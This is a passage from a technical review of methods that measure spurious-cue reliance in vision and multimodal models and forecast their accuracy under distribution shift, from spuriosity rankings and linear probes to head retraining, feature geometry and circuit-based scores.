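Rankings that avoid human annotation can make it even harder to separate the effect of a spurious cue from that of a small or hidden object. *Spuriosity Rankings for Free* (2023) runs an object detector on each ImageNet image and sorts the images by how confidently it finds the object named by the label. The highest-scoring images are supposed to be free of spurious cues. They should show the object clearly, but they can still contain a cue, such as the water around a clearly visible otter. An accuracy gap measured on this ranking would therefore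 mix the two effects.

Most datasets also have no true ranking to check against. *Sebra* (2025), which also ranks images without annotators, therefore checks its ranking on datasets with labels for two spurious attributes, one stronger than the other. The correct order starts with images in which both attributes are aligned, then those in which only the stronger one is, then those in which only the weaker one is, and finally those in which both conflict. Another check is to train one model on the highest-ranked images and another on the lowest-ranked ones. If the ranking is good, the model trained on low-ranked images should do better on an unbiased test set. Both checks require attribute labels or balanced data, which a ranking is supposed to make unnecessary.

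### Spurious gaps in multimodal models

The most extensive later use of the gap is on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to propose 32 possible cues for each object, discarded unsuitable ones, and used an object detector to rank images by each remaining cue. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture. The gap is the share of "yes" answers on the $K$ images with the highest detector scores minus the share on the $K$ with the lowest. For each object, they reported the cue with the largest gap.

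Picking the largest of many noisy gaps produces a positive number even when no cue has any effect. With 50 images at each end and 90% accuracy, the standard error of one gap is 6 points, and the largest of 16 independent random gaps would average about 11. Hosseini and colleagues measured this directly by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. On the 15 Hard ImageNet classes, with $K = 50$, they also computed gaps from the original ranking, which uses annotated neural features:

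| Model | *SpurLens* ranking | Neural-feature ranking | Largest of 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 |

For Qwen2-VL, the *SpurLens* gap is barely larger than the random one, so there is little evidence that the chosen cues mattered. The effects are clearer for the other three models. The random baseline unfairly makes the neural-feature gaps look unimpressive. These gaps come from one fixed ranking per class, and a single random ranking would have an average gap of zero. With a standard error of under 2 points over the 15 classes, gaps of 5.8 to 12.1 points are real differences between the two ends of the ranking. These results are a modest replication of the method from *Spuriosity Rankings* on models very different from the 89 classifiers.

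The detector's rankings seem sound. Hosseini and colleagues had people label whether the cue was present for 20 pairs of objects and cues. The gaps computed from these labels correlated at 0.988 with the original gaps. The gaps shrank as $K$ increased, because the extra images were less extreme, and levelled off at around $K = 60$. A gap measured with ten images at each end therefore can't be compared with one measured with 50 or 100.

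Hosseini and colleagues also measured a gap on images without the object. On 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, wrongly detected the object in 18.8% of the images with the strongest cue and 1.9% of those with the weakest.

One of their side experiments bears on whether models share the same weak classes. They trained linear classifiers on the image features inside Qwen2-VL and compared the classifiers' class-wise gaps with the full model's on the neural-feature ranking. The correlation was only 0.25 (0.48 for ranks), even though both systems used the same image features. These estimates are very imprecise because there were only 15 classes, but they don't support the idea that the high correlation between ImageNet classifiers carries over to models that answer questions.

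Hosseini and colleagues caution that the *SpurLens* results can't be used to compare models directly. The method searches for a strong cue for each model but doesn't guarantee finding the strongest one.

### From a gap to a forecast

A formula in the appendix to *SpurLens* shows what it would take to turn a gap into a forecast. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a class's images that lack the cue, and let $A^{\text{with}}$ and $A^{\text{without}}$ be the accuracies with and without it. Overall accuracy on the class is

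$$A = A^{\text{with}} - \alpha\,(A^{\text{with}} - A^{\text{without}})$$

If the new data differ only in that the cue is missing from a share $\alpha'$ of the images, the change in accuracy is

$$S - A = -(\alpha' - \alpha)\,(A^{\text{with}} - A^{\text{without}})$$

Suppose that 10% of the familiar otter pictures and 60% of the new ones lack water. With an accuracy gap of 20 points, accuracy on otters should fall by 10 points. If the share of pictures without water stays the same, accuracy shouldn't fall, however large the gap.

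Using a measured spurious gap in this formula will probably overstate the fall in accuracy, because the gap compares the most extreme images and most photographs lie between them. The forecaster also has to estimate $\alpha'$, and the formula assumes that nothing else about the images changes.

That last assumption is the hardest to defend. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues note that both ends of their ranking are in-distribution. Their low-spuriosity otter images still come from ImageNet, so they were collected and labelled like the rest. A trail camera's night photo of an otter may lack water too, but it also differs in lighting, resolution and framing. The published version of their study doesn't compare spurious gaps with accuracy on any external shifted test set, so it doesn't show whether models with smaller gaps lose less accuracy on images like the trail camera's.

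## Reading reliance from the judged model's own weights and activations

Anyone with a model's weights can check directly how its head uses its neural features. One measure is the share of a logit that comes from spurious features, and another is the change in accuracy after removing a spurious direction from the activations. Probing for the spurious cue and training a new head on balanced data do not use the original head, so each gives the same result for any two models that differ only in their heads.

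### The share of a logit

A logit is a sum of contributions $w_{ij}\,r_j(x)$, so the obvious score is the part of the sum that comes from the features labelled spurious for class $i$, the set $\mathcal{S}_i$. That ratio needs some repair. Adding the same number to a feature's weight for every class changes the ratio but not the prediction, because only differences between logits matter. A feature with the same activation on every image also contributes to the logit, although it acts like part of the constant $b_i$. We can avoid both problems by comparing the predicted class $i$ with the runner-up $k$ and subtracting each feature's average activation $\bar r_j$:

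$$c_j(x) = (w_{ij}-w_{kj})\,(r_j(x)-\bar r_j), \qquad \text{share}(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}_i}|c_j(x)|}{\sum_j |c_j(x)|}$$

The absolute values keep the denominator from approaching zero when core and spurious contributions cancel.

In the earlier two-feature example, the head's single score is already the difference between two logits, and both features average zero if the classes are equally common. A typical aligned example of class $+1$ has an activation of 2 on both features. With weights $(1, 0.85)$, the core feature contributes 2 and the spurious feature 1.7, so the spurious feature's share is $1.7/3.7 = 46\%$. On a typical conflicting example, the spurious contribution is $-1.7$ and the score drops from 3.7 to 0.3, but the share is still 46%. If the share were above 50%, the head would misclassify the typical conflicting example.

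It is hard in practice to tell which of the judged model's features are spurious. Annotators labelled the features of a robust surrogate, and the features of an ordinary network are harder to recognize. For the Waterbirds dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues ran a model on complete images, on the same birds against plain grey, and on the same backgrounds without birds. The logit for the complete image was close to the sum of the other two, a pattern they call logit additivity. Running the model on the two parts separately therefore shows how much the bird and the background each contribute, without any feature labels. But Waterbirds images are composites, and the approximation may be worse for photographs in which the object and its surroundings affect each other's appearance.

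### Removing a direction from the activations

A cue can also be spread over many features, none of which an annotator would call spurious. Deng and colleagues therefore look for a direction. If $\mu_{s=1}$ and $\mu_{s=0}$ are the average feature vectors of images with and without the attribute, they compute

$$u = \frac{\mu_{s=1}-\mu_{s=0}}{\lVert \mu_{s=1}-\mu_{s=0}\rVert}, \qquad \tilde r = r - \langle r, u\rangle\, u$$

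and pass $\tilde r$ to the unchanged head. The score for a group $g$ is $A_g(r) - A_g(\tilde r)$, its accuracy before the removal minus its accuracy afterwards. A positive value means that the head did better with the direction than without it.

The two-feature example shows how much class information $u$ can carry. Let the attribute be the class that the cue points to. Because the cue is right 95% of the time, the average activations (core, spurious) are $(1.8, 2)$ when it points to class $+1$ and $(-1.8, -2)$ when it points to class $-1$. The direction between them contains almost as much of the core feature as of the spurious one. Averaging within a class avoids this. In class $+1$, the averages are $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$, which differ only in the spurious feature. The two directions lead to very different results:

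| Accuracy on aligned / conflicting examples | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 97.7% / 97.7% | 99.8% / 59.0% |
| Within-class direction removed | 97.7% / 97.7% | 97.7% / 97.7% |
| Pooled direction removed | 55.9% / 99.8% | 55.9% / 99.8% |

Removing the within-class direction changes nothing for the head that ignores the cue, while the other head gains 38.7 points on conflicting examples, so the test is correct for both. When the pooled direction is removed instead, the first head loses 41.8 points on aligned examples, even though it gives the spurious feature no weight. The loss would usually be smaller in a real network, which has many more directions that carry core information, but the error would be of the same kind. However, the within-class direction requires labelled conflicting examples, which a forecast is meant to do without.

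Deng and colleagues used the pooled direction and plotted only the absolute difference between two groups' accuracy changes. On CelebA, that difference was 55.5 points for a model trained with Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. The model's worst-group accuracy was still about 80%, so a large difference doesn't mean a model will fail. They also point out that the absolute difference can't distinguish a cue that the head uses from one that interferes with its predictions.

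### A probe for the spurious attribute

A linear probe fits weights $a$ and a constant $d$ so that

$$p(s=1 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a^\top r + d)}}$$

predicts the attribute from frozen activations, and the score is the probe's accuracy on held-out images. The head's weights $w$ don't appear in it. In the two-feature example, a probe that reads only the spurious feature is 97.7% accurate whichever head sits on top, but the heads' accuracies on conflicting examples are 97.7% and 59.0%.

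The CelebA results from Deng and colleagues show the same thing in trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair in six ways, with and without a penalty on the distance between the average features of men and women who have the same hair color. They then probed each network for gender:

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Gender probe | Worst-group accuracy with penalty | Gender probe with penalty |
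|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.9% | 93.2% | 54.6% | 80.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Debiasing Alternate Networks | 64.4% | 92.8% | 65.4% | 65.2% |
| Head retraining | 80.6% | 91.9% | 81.9% | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 93.4% | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 72.2% |

Without the penalty, probe accuracy is nearly constant while worst-group accuracy almost doubles from the first row to the last. The penalty makes probe accuracy vary more, but the variation doesn't help predict worst-group accuracy. The network with the most recoverable gender information (86.6%) has the second-highest worst-group accuracy. The network with the least has the second-lowest, although its probe accuracy of 61.4% is close to the 58% or so that always guessing "woman" would achieve on CelebA. A model can do badly on its worst group for reasons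 other than gender, but that also limits what a gender probe can forecast.

A probe's accuracy at predicting a spurious feature can fall while the network learns a task strongly correlated with that feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) probed pretrained networks for gender before and after training them to classify hair color on CelebA. Gender became harder to predict from many of the networks, although standard training on this data typically leaves worst-group accuracy below 50%. On Waterbirds, they found no consistent change in how well the background could be predicted.

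The result also depends on where the probe is attached. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained probes for the class label throughout a vision transformer and took the best layer for each type of component. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a probe on the activations inside the feedforward blocks reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for a probe on the output of a whole transformer block, the usual choice. On images with speckle noise, the feedforward probe did better, with 63.4% compared with 59.8%. These probes predicted classes rather than spurious attributes, but comparing models with probes for spurious attributes would also need a fixed rule for choosing the location.

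### A new head trained on balanced data

Head retraining asks how well the features support the task once the spurious correlation is gone. Kirichenko and colleagues discard the original head and keep all other layers fixed. From held-out data, they take every example of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others. On this balanced set $D$ they fit a new linear head by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero:

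$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(w^\top r(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

They repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The score is the worst-group accuracy of the resulting classifier. It was much higher than the original model's on all four of their main benchmarks, which include CivilComments, where the model must detect toxic comments and the spurious cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims:

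| Dataset | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer roughly matches a method that trains the whole network with group labels. As in the test with grey backgrounds, the problem was mainly in the head. The gain on MultiNLI is smaller, so either BERT's features separate that task's core information less cleanly or a linear head can't extract it.

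A network doesn't always learn the core features well enough for a new head to use them. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks on composite images, with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle in every training image, the new head couldn't recover the vehicle reliably. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch rose from 6.9% to only 53.9%, because about 4,800 images are too few to learn good bird features. On CelebA, which is much larger, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0%.

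### What retrained heads imply for a score taken from the representation

If most of the difference between fragile and robust models lies in the head, a score that leaves out the head will miss it. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether the difference lies there by giving new heads to models trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and group DRO had 90.6%. With new heads trained on balanced data, the two models reached 91.1% and 90.0%, which closed the 21.8-point gap. Across all six of their datasets, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points once the models had new heads.

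A representation score can also rank models in the wrong order. When Izmailov and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the CelebA model trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before head retraining, about 5 points below the best, and the highest afterward.

They then trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays, using many architectures and kinds of pretraining. Worst-group accuracy with a new head rose almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. With the original heads, the relationship was looser on Waterbirds and CelebA. Many Waterbirds models had worst-group accuracies of around 20%, largely regardless of their in-distribution accuracy.

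Retrained-head accuracy mostly follows in-distribution accuracy, which limits its value for forecasting. It probably does little to explain why two models with equal in-distribution accuracy differ in accuracy on their worst groups.

Accuracy with a new head partly reflects features learned in pretraining rather than from the task. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new head, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes many of the same bird species, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%.

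A low score is more informative than a high one. If a head trained on balanced data does badly on the worst group, as in the Waterbirds network without pretraining, the original head is unlikely to do better. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining couldn't improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that the new head's accuracy is close to the best a linear head can achieve. But when the score is high, the original head may do well or badly. One of Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds models, trained with ten times the usual weight decay, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% with its original head and 88.0% with its new one. Its in-distribution accuracy was a clearer warning, at 94.4% instead of the usual 98.1%.

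Head retraining also needs balanced, group-labelled data, and anyone with that data could measure the original model's worst-group accuracy directly. The method is therefore better suited to diagnosis and repair than to forecasting.

### Predicting reliance from extractability and training data

Decodability might help predict reliance when combined with information about the training data, even if it is weak evidence of use on its own. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) set out to predict which feature a language model will rely on from how easily the target and spurious features can be extracted and how often the training examples separate them. The idea is that a model is more likely to adopt an easily extracted cue when few training examples show that it is unreliable.

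A training example separates the spurious feature from the core feature when the spurious cue appears without its usual label. In MultiNLI's training set, Kirichenko and colleagues count 14,671 sentence pairs with a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. Of these, 11,158 are contradictions and the other 3,513 (24%) are not. In Waterbirds, only 184 of the 1,241 training images with water backgrounds (15%) show a landbird. Such counts require labels for the cue but no access to the trained model.

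An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues isolates the effect of separation in images. They colored handwritten digits so that each class usually had its own color, and varied how often it did. Worst-group accuracy was 85.1% when 80% of training digits had their class's color, 66.0% at 90%, 40.8% at 95%, and zero at 99.5%. Over the same range, a new head's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 80.4%. The new head's score ranks these networks correctly but doesn't show that worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

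A forecast based on the pretrained model and the training data is the same for all copies of a model that differ only in random seed, so it cannot predict differences in their accuracy. Every BERT copy in the HANS comparison would get the same forecast.

### Average features as a measure of bias

*BiasFlow* offers an index, IBMI, that compares average features and so requires no training, unlike probes and new heads. With two classes, IBMI is essentially the squared cosine of the angle between the direction that separates the classes' average features and the direction that separates the averages for the two values of the attribute. A value near 1 means that the directions nearly coincide.

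Deng and colleagues warn against reading a high value as reliance on the attribute. In the two-feature example, the average for class $+1$ is $(2, 1.8)$ and the average for a cue pointing to that class is $(1.8, 2)$, which gives an index of 0.99. If the second feature were pure noise, the averages would be $(2, 0)$ and $(1.8, 0)$, and the index would be exactly 1. The average would then differ between cue values only because the cue and the class occur together.

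On CelebA, standard training had a lower index than group DRO despite its lower worst-group accuracy, which is the reverse of the expected order. With a ResNet-18, standard training had the lowest index of the six methods (0.404) and the lowest worst-group accuracy (43.9%), while group DRO had 0.466 and 86.3%. With a ResNet-50, standard training had 0.559 and 49.1%, and group DRO had 0.650 and 88.0%.

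Deng and colleagues present their geometric measures as complements to worst-group accuracy, not as proof of reliance. They put more weight on the stress test that trains a new head on the biased data, in which group DRO fell to 40.7%. Without the penalty, all six networks scored between 36.5% and 45.4%, however robust their original heads had been. The penalty raised group DRO's score to 64.1%. The test shows what would happen if someone reused the features, so a low score doesn't mean the existing classifier will fail.

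The stress test doesn't reliably forecast the effects of further training either. When *BiasFlow* continued to train the whole networks on the biased data, group DRO with the penalty fell to 44.4% despite its good result in the stress test. Head retraining with the penalty had scored only 44.4% in the stress test but kept 63.5% after further training, although the latter figure varied widely over the three runs. *BiasFlow* doesn't test whether any of its measures forecasts worst-group accuracy better than in-distribution accuracy does.

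### Tracing a cue through the layers

All the measures so far examine the features at one point in the network. Wang and Lu instead follow a cue from layer to layer. They run the same classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At layer $l$, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the rest of the network continue. If $z_c(x)$ is the original logit for the predicted class, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ the logit for the copy and $z_{l,c}$ the logit after the replacement, then

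$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x)-z_{l,c}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

is the fraction of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes. They call it withdrawability. A value near 1 means that the cue still acts through its original location, and a value near 0 means that its influence has already spread elsewhere.

In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, withdrawability fell to a low level and stayed there for 86% to 93% of the analyzed images from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Removing the cue's activations after that point does little, so the classifier keeps using the cue. The best layer for a correction came before that point in 83% to 91% of cases, and correcting there instead of later raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 9 points.

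Withdrawability measures where a cue can still be removed. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how much the cue matters. Suppose removing the water from an otter picture lowers one model's otter logit by 3, and replacing the activations at some layer lowers it by 2.4. If the figures for a second model are 0.3 and 0.24, both models have a withdrawability of 0.8, although the first depends on water ten times as much. The denominator, which is the drop from removing the water, is more useful for judging reliance.

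The method needs a mask for the cue and a matching image without the cue, so it works only for cues that someone has already identified and located. Wang and Lu use "predictive validity" to mean that the measured depth predicts where a correction stops working. Their main experiments don't compare how well withdrawability and in-distribution accuracy forecast accuracy under shift.

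## Forecasting from representation geometry and circuits without naming a cue

Masks, rankings and probes can only test for cues that someone has already found. Several groups have therefore looked for internal measurements that forecast accuracy on new data without a list of cues. Most have compared these measurements directly with behavioral baselines.

### The shape of a class in feature space

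The penultimate-layer activations for one image are a point in a space with one dimension per neural feature, so the images of a class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues make forecasts from the shapes of these clouds. One of their simpler measures is the participation ratio, which roughly counts the directions in which a cloud varies. If $\lambda_l$ is the variance along the cloud's $l$-th principal direction, the ratio is

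$$D_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_l \lambda_l\right)^2}{\sum_l \lambda_l^2}$$

Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of $16/4 = 4$. If one direction has a variance of 3.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the total variance is the same, but the ratio is $16/13.72 \approx 1.2$.

The participation ratio doesn't take into account how the clouds of different classes lie relative to each other. Chou and colleagues' preferred measures do, and they come from a test of how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes. The test projects the features onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and checks whether the classes are still separable. The smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time is

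$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

for $P$ classes. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts directions of variation, like the participation ratio, but gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the spread of a cloud relative to its center. The effective utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than separating them requires. It approaches 0 if each class shrinks to a single point.

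For two classes with an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, $N_{\text{crit}} = 20/1.8 = 11.1$. If the effective dimension falls to 8, $N_{\text{crit}}$ falls to 8.9, so the familiar classes become easier to separate. Chou and colleagues found that a lower effective dimension nevertheless forecasts worse results on new classes. They suggest that such a network has specialized too much and kept only the few directions needed to separate the familiar classes.

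To establish this pattern, Chou and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 with two optimizers. For each architecture and optimizer, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network and trained a new linear head on CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10. The head's test accuracy was the outcome to forecast. In-distribution accuracy correlated weakly and inconsistently with the head's accuracy, while the participation ratio, effective dimension and effective utility correlated strongly with it in every architecture. These measures worked about as well when computed on training images as on held-out ones.

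Untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension, but they generalize poorly. Chou and colleagues therefore limit their claim to trained networks with similar in-distribution accuracy.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

Their second experiment was closer to how people choose models. PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures, and version 2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues took 20 such architectures and asked which version's frozen features would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made a prediction only when effective dimension and effective utility both favored the same version by more than the measurement error. Three architectures illustrate the range of results:

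| Architecture | Version | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | 1 | 11.35 | 77.04% | 53.96% | 40.37% |
| | 2 | 9.19 | 79.67% | 40.46% | 22.99% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 1 | 9.19 | 78.47% | 42.34% | 27.64% |
| | 2 | 10.59 | 81.60% | 47.50% | 28.03% |
| ViT-H/14 (transformer) | 1 | 9.89 | 85.71% | 85.48% | 46.91% |
| | 2 | 8.32 | 88.55% | 88.88% | 55.17% |

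For the RegNet, the version with lower ImageNet accuracy was far better on cars and aircraft, as predicted from its geometry, but the same prediction was wrong for ViT-H/14.

Overall, Chou and colleagues report that geometry identified the better version in 73.02% of comparisons (92 of 126) and in-distribution accuracy did so in 37.22%. The counts are not quite consistent. They say that geometry favored version 1 in 14 architectures and version 2 in one, which would give 135 comparisons across nine datasets. Their table lists only 14 architectures, and its rows add up to 92 of 126. The in-distribution accuracy figure seems to cover a different set, because no whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, while 67 out of 180 does, and all 20 architectures would give 180 comparisons.

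In-distribution accuracy correctly predicted the better version in only 40 of the table's 126 comparisons, with one tie, so the mismatch doesn't favor geometry. A more serious problem is that version 1 was usually better, so always choosing it would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). Geometry's entire advantage over this rule comes from the Wide ResNet, where it pointed to version 2 and was right on eight of nine datasets. For the three transformers, it was right in 12 of 27 comparisons.

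The architectures are also not independent tests, since many of the version 2 weights probably share training recipe changes that hurt transfer. Effective dimension and utility weren't the only geometric measures that predicted the better version. Others, alone or in pairs, did so in 62% to 76% of comparisons. When Chou and colleagues trained the whole network, rather than only a new head, on flowers or cars, both versions reached similar accuracy.

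### New classes are a different kind of shift

Both experiments tested a new head on new classes rather than the original head on changed images of the original classes. Chou and colleagues came closer to testing the latter with CIFAR-10C, which adds corruptions such as noise, fog and blur to CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10C, in-distribution accuracy was the strongest predictor, though not in every case, and the link between compressed clouds and poor accuracy did not hold.

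They connect low dimension and utility to shortcut learning, because a network that relies on a few cues should use few directions. This is an interpretation, since they didn't vary a spurious cue or measure reliance on one. High dimension could also come from spurious features. A network that encodes water, lawns and feeding bowls will have wider clouds than one that encodes only otters, and a new head could use that information well on a dataset of landscapes. But we couldn't tell from the width of the clouds how much weight the original head gives to the water.

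### Circuits and the depth at which a model decides

Measuring the paths that lead to a model's output avoids this problem because the original head is part of the measurement. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, do this for vision transformers. They treat the network as a graph whose edges carry information from one component to later ones. Researchers call the part of such a graph that produces a behavior a circuit. Instead of deciding whether each edge is in or out, Peng and colleagues give every edge a weight. Paper Notes' *Inside-Out*, a summary on a website that covers research papers, gives the definition as

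$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\setminus e}(x),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output on image $x$, $M_{\setminus e}(x)$ is its output after the removal of edge $e$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Removing an edge means replacing what it carries with its average over the dataset. The definition compares the model only with itself, so it needs no labels.

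We can apply it to the earlier two-feature example with weights $(1, 0.85)$, where a typical aligned example has a score of 3.7. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, the model is 97.6% confident. Removing the core feature lowers the score to 1.7 and confidence to 84.6%, for a divergence of 0.17. Removing the spurious feature lowers the score to 2, for a divergence of 0.10, so the core feature's edge gets the larger weight.

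A vision transformer has too many edges to remove one at a time, so Peng and colleagues estimate each edge's weight from gradients. The supplement to *Inside-Out* compares circuit-extraction methods by how far a circuit's behavior departs from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. On Waterbirds, the departure was 0.242 for a version of the chosen method, 0.754 for random circuits and 0.053 for the best alternative. The circuits are a useful approximation, and the method was chosen partly for its speed.

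Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) reduces the edge weights to one number for comparing models. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the deep layers' total weight to the shallow layers' total. The version that did best counts only connections to the output. If deep layers contribute 6 and shallow layers 1.5, the score is $\log 4 = 1.39$. According to Paper Notes, Peng and colleagues chose this ratio after a statistical search for dependence patterns associated with good generalization. Models that generalized well depended more on deep layers. If the search used the same tasks as the later evaluation, the reported correlations will be somewhat too high.

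The proposed explanation is that deep layers encode abstract content while shallow layers encode superficial cues. That may be true for texture or image style, but it fits spurious objects and backgrounds less well, since Singla and Feizi found water and wire features in the penultimate layer. A model that relies on water at that depth could have a high DDB.

### How much Dependency Depth Bias improves the forecast

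Peng and colleagues tested DDB on PACS, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from camera traps at four locations. For PACS and Terra Incognita, they trained on one domain, such as sketches or a single camera location, and tested on each of the others. They started the models from six sets of weights, including random weights, CLIP weights and ImageNet-pretrained weights, and varied the hyperparameters. In half of the settings, they trained only the head. This gave 72 models for Camelyon17 and 144 for each training domain of the other two datasets.

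DDB needs unlabelled images from the target setting. The baselines included in-distribution accuracy, several confidence measures and ATC. The reported mean gain of 13.4% is a difference in points. Peng and colleagues averaged $R^2$ and two rank correlations, and DDB reached 0.766 while in-distribution accuracy, the best baseline overall, reached 0.632. The supporting figures, as Paper Notes gives them, are:

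| Dataset | DDB: $R^2$ | DDB: rank correlation | Best alternative: $R^2$ | Best alternative: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.862 | 0.897 | 0.765 (in-distribution accuracy) | 0.878 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.588 (ATC) | 0.802 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.714 | 0.838 | 0.684 (another version of DDB) | 0.813 |

DDB's lead is much larger in $R^2$ than in rank correlation, where it is about 0.02 on each dataset. $R^2$ penalizes curved relationships, and in raw percentages, in-distribution accuracy usually has a curved relationship with accuracy under shift. Someone choosing a model also cares mainly about the ranking. On PACS, in-distribution accuracy ranked the models better than DDB did in two of the 12 tasks. But no single baseline was the best alternative everywhere. By the combined measure, in-distribution accuracy averaged about 0.55 on Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita,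 compared with 0.73 for DDB, so DDB was more consistent.

DDB's correlations also come from models that range from poor to excellent. On PACS, models that started from random weights averaged 47.7% in-distribution and 20.1% shifted accuracy, while those pretrained on ImageNet-21k averaged 96.6% and 67.7%. OpenAI's CLIP models are a harder case because they averaged lower in-distribution accuracy than the ImageNet-21k models (92.1%) but slightly higher shifted accuracy (69.5%). The overall correlations don't show whether DDB ranks such close models correctly.

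### Monitoring one model as its data change

Peng and colleagues' other measure, Circuit Shift Score, forecasts which new data a single model will do badly on. They extract one circuit from in-distribution images and another from unlabelled target images, then measure the distance between the two. The best version compares the rank order of the circuits' edge weights.

Suppose that four edges have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 on familiar images and 4, 5, 1 and 2 on new ones. The first two edges have swapped ranks, and so have the last two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.6. The correlation would be 1 if the ranks had not changed, so the drop indicates that the model is reaching its decisions differently.

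*Inside-Out* tested this on PACS, Camelyon17, ImageNet and the satellite-image dataset FMoW, with one model per dataset. The average of the three correlation measures was 0.811, compared with 0.470 for ATC, the best baseline overall. The difference between these averages is the reported gain of 34.1%. The abstract on the paper's conference page gives different gains, 11.0% for DDB and 45.3% for Circuit Shift Score, so the averages evidently changed between versions.

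Circuit Shift Score's advantage over the baselines varies a lot by dataset. On Camelyon17, its $R^2$ was 0.519, compared with 0.036 for the best baseline. On ImageNet, its $R^2$ was 0.953, and ATC was about as good at 0.942. The rank correlation of 0.983 on PACS is less impressive than it looks because it comes from nine datasets that Peng and colleagues made by randomly splitting each of three domains into three parts.

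To turn the score into an alarm, they calibrated it on labeled copies of ordinary images that had been corrupted or stylized. The alarm threshold is the score at which accuracy on these copies falls to an unacceptable level. The threshold will be wrong if circuits relate to accuracy differently under real shifts.

A reversed cue could be one such shift. In the two-feature example, a typical conflicting example has a score of 0.3. Removing the core feature changes the output by 0.38, and removing the spurious feature changes it by 0.22. Both changes are larger than on aligned examples, but the core feature still ranks first. A distance based on rank order would therefore detect no change, although accuracy falls from 99.8% to 59.0% because the model still uses the cue as before and the cue now points to the wrong class. Real networks have many more edges, some of which may change rank, but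 a reversed cue won't necessarily change the computation. *Inside-Out* uses Waterbirds to compare circuit-extraction methods, while its forecasting datasets involve changes in style, hospital, location and image quality.

### Comparing circuits across training domains

Both of Peng and colleagues' measures need images from the target. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try to do without them. They require training data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each class, they extract a circuit in each domain and compare circuits with a graph kernel, a function that returns a similarity between 0 and 1. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, the Circuit Alignment Score for $c$ classes is

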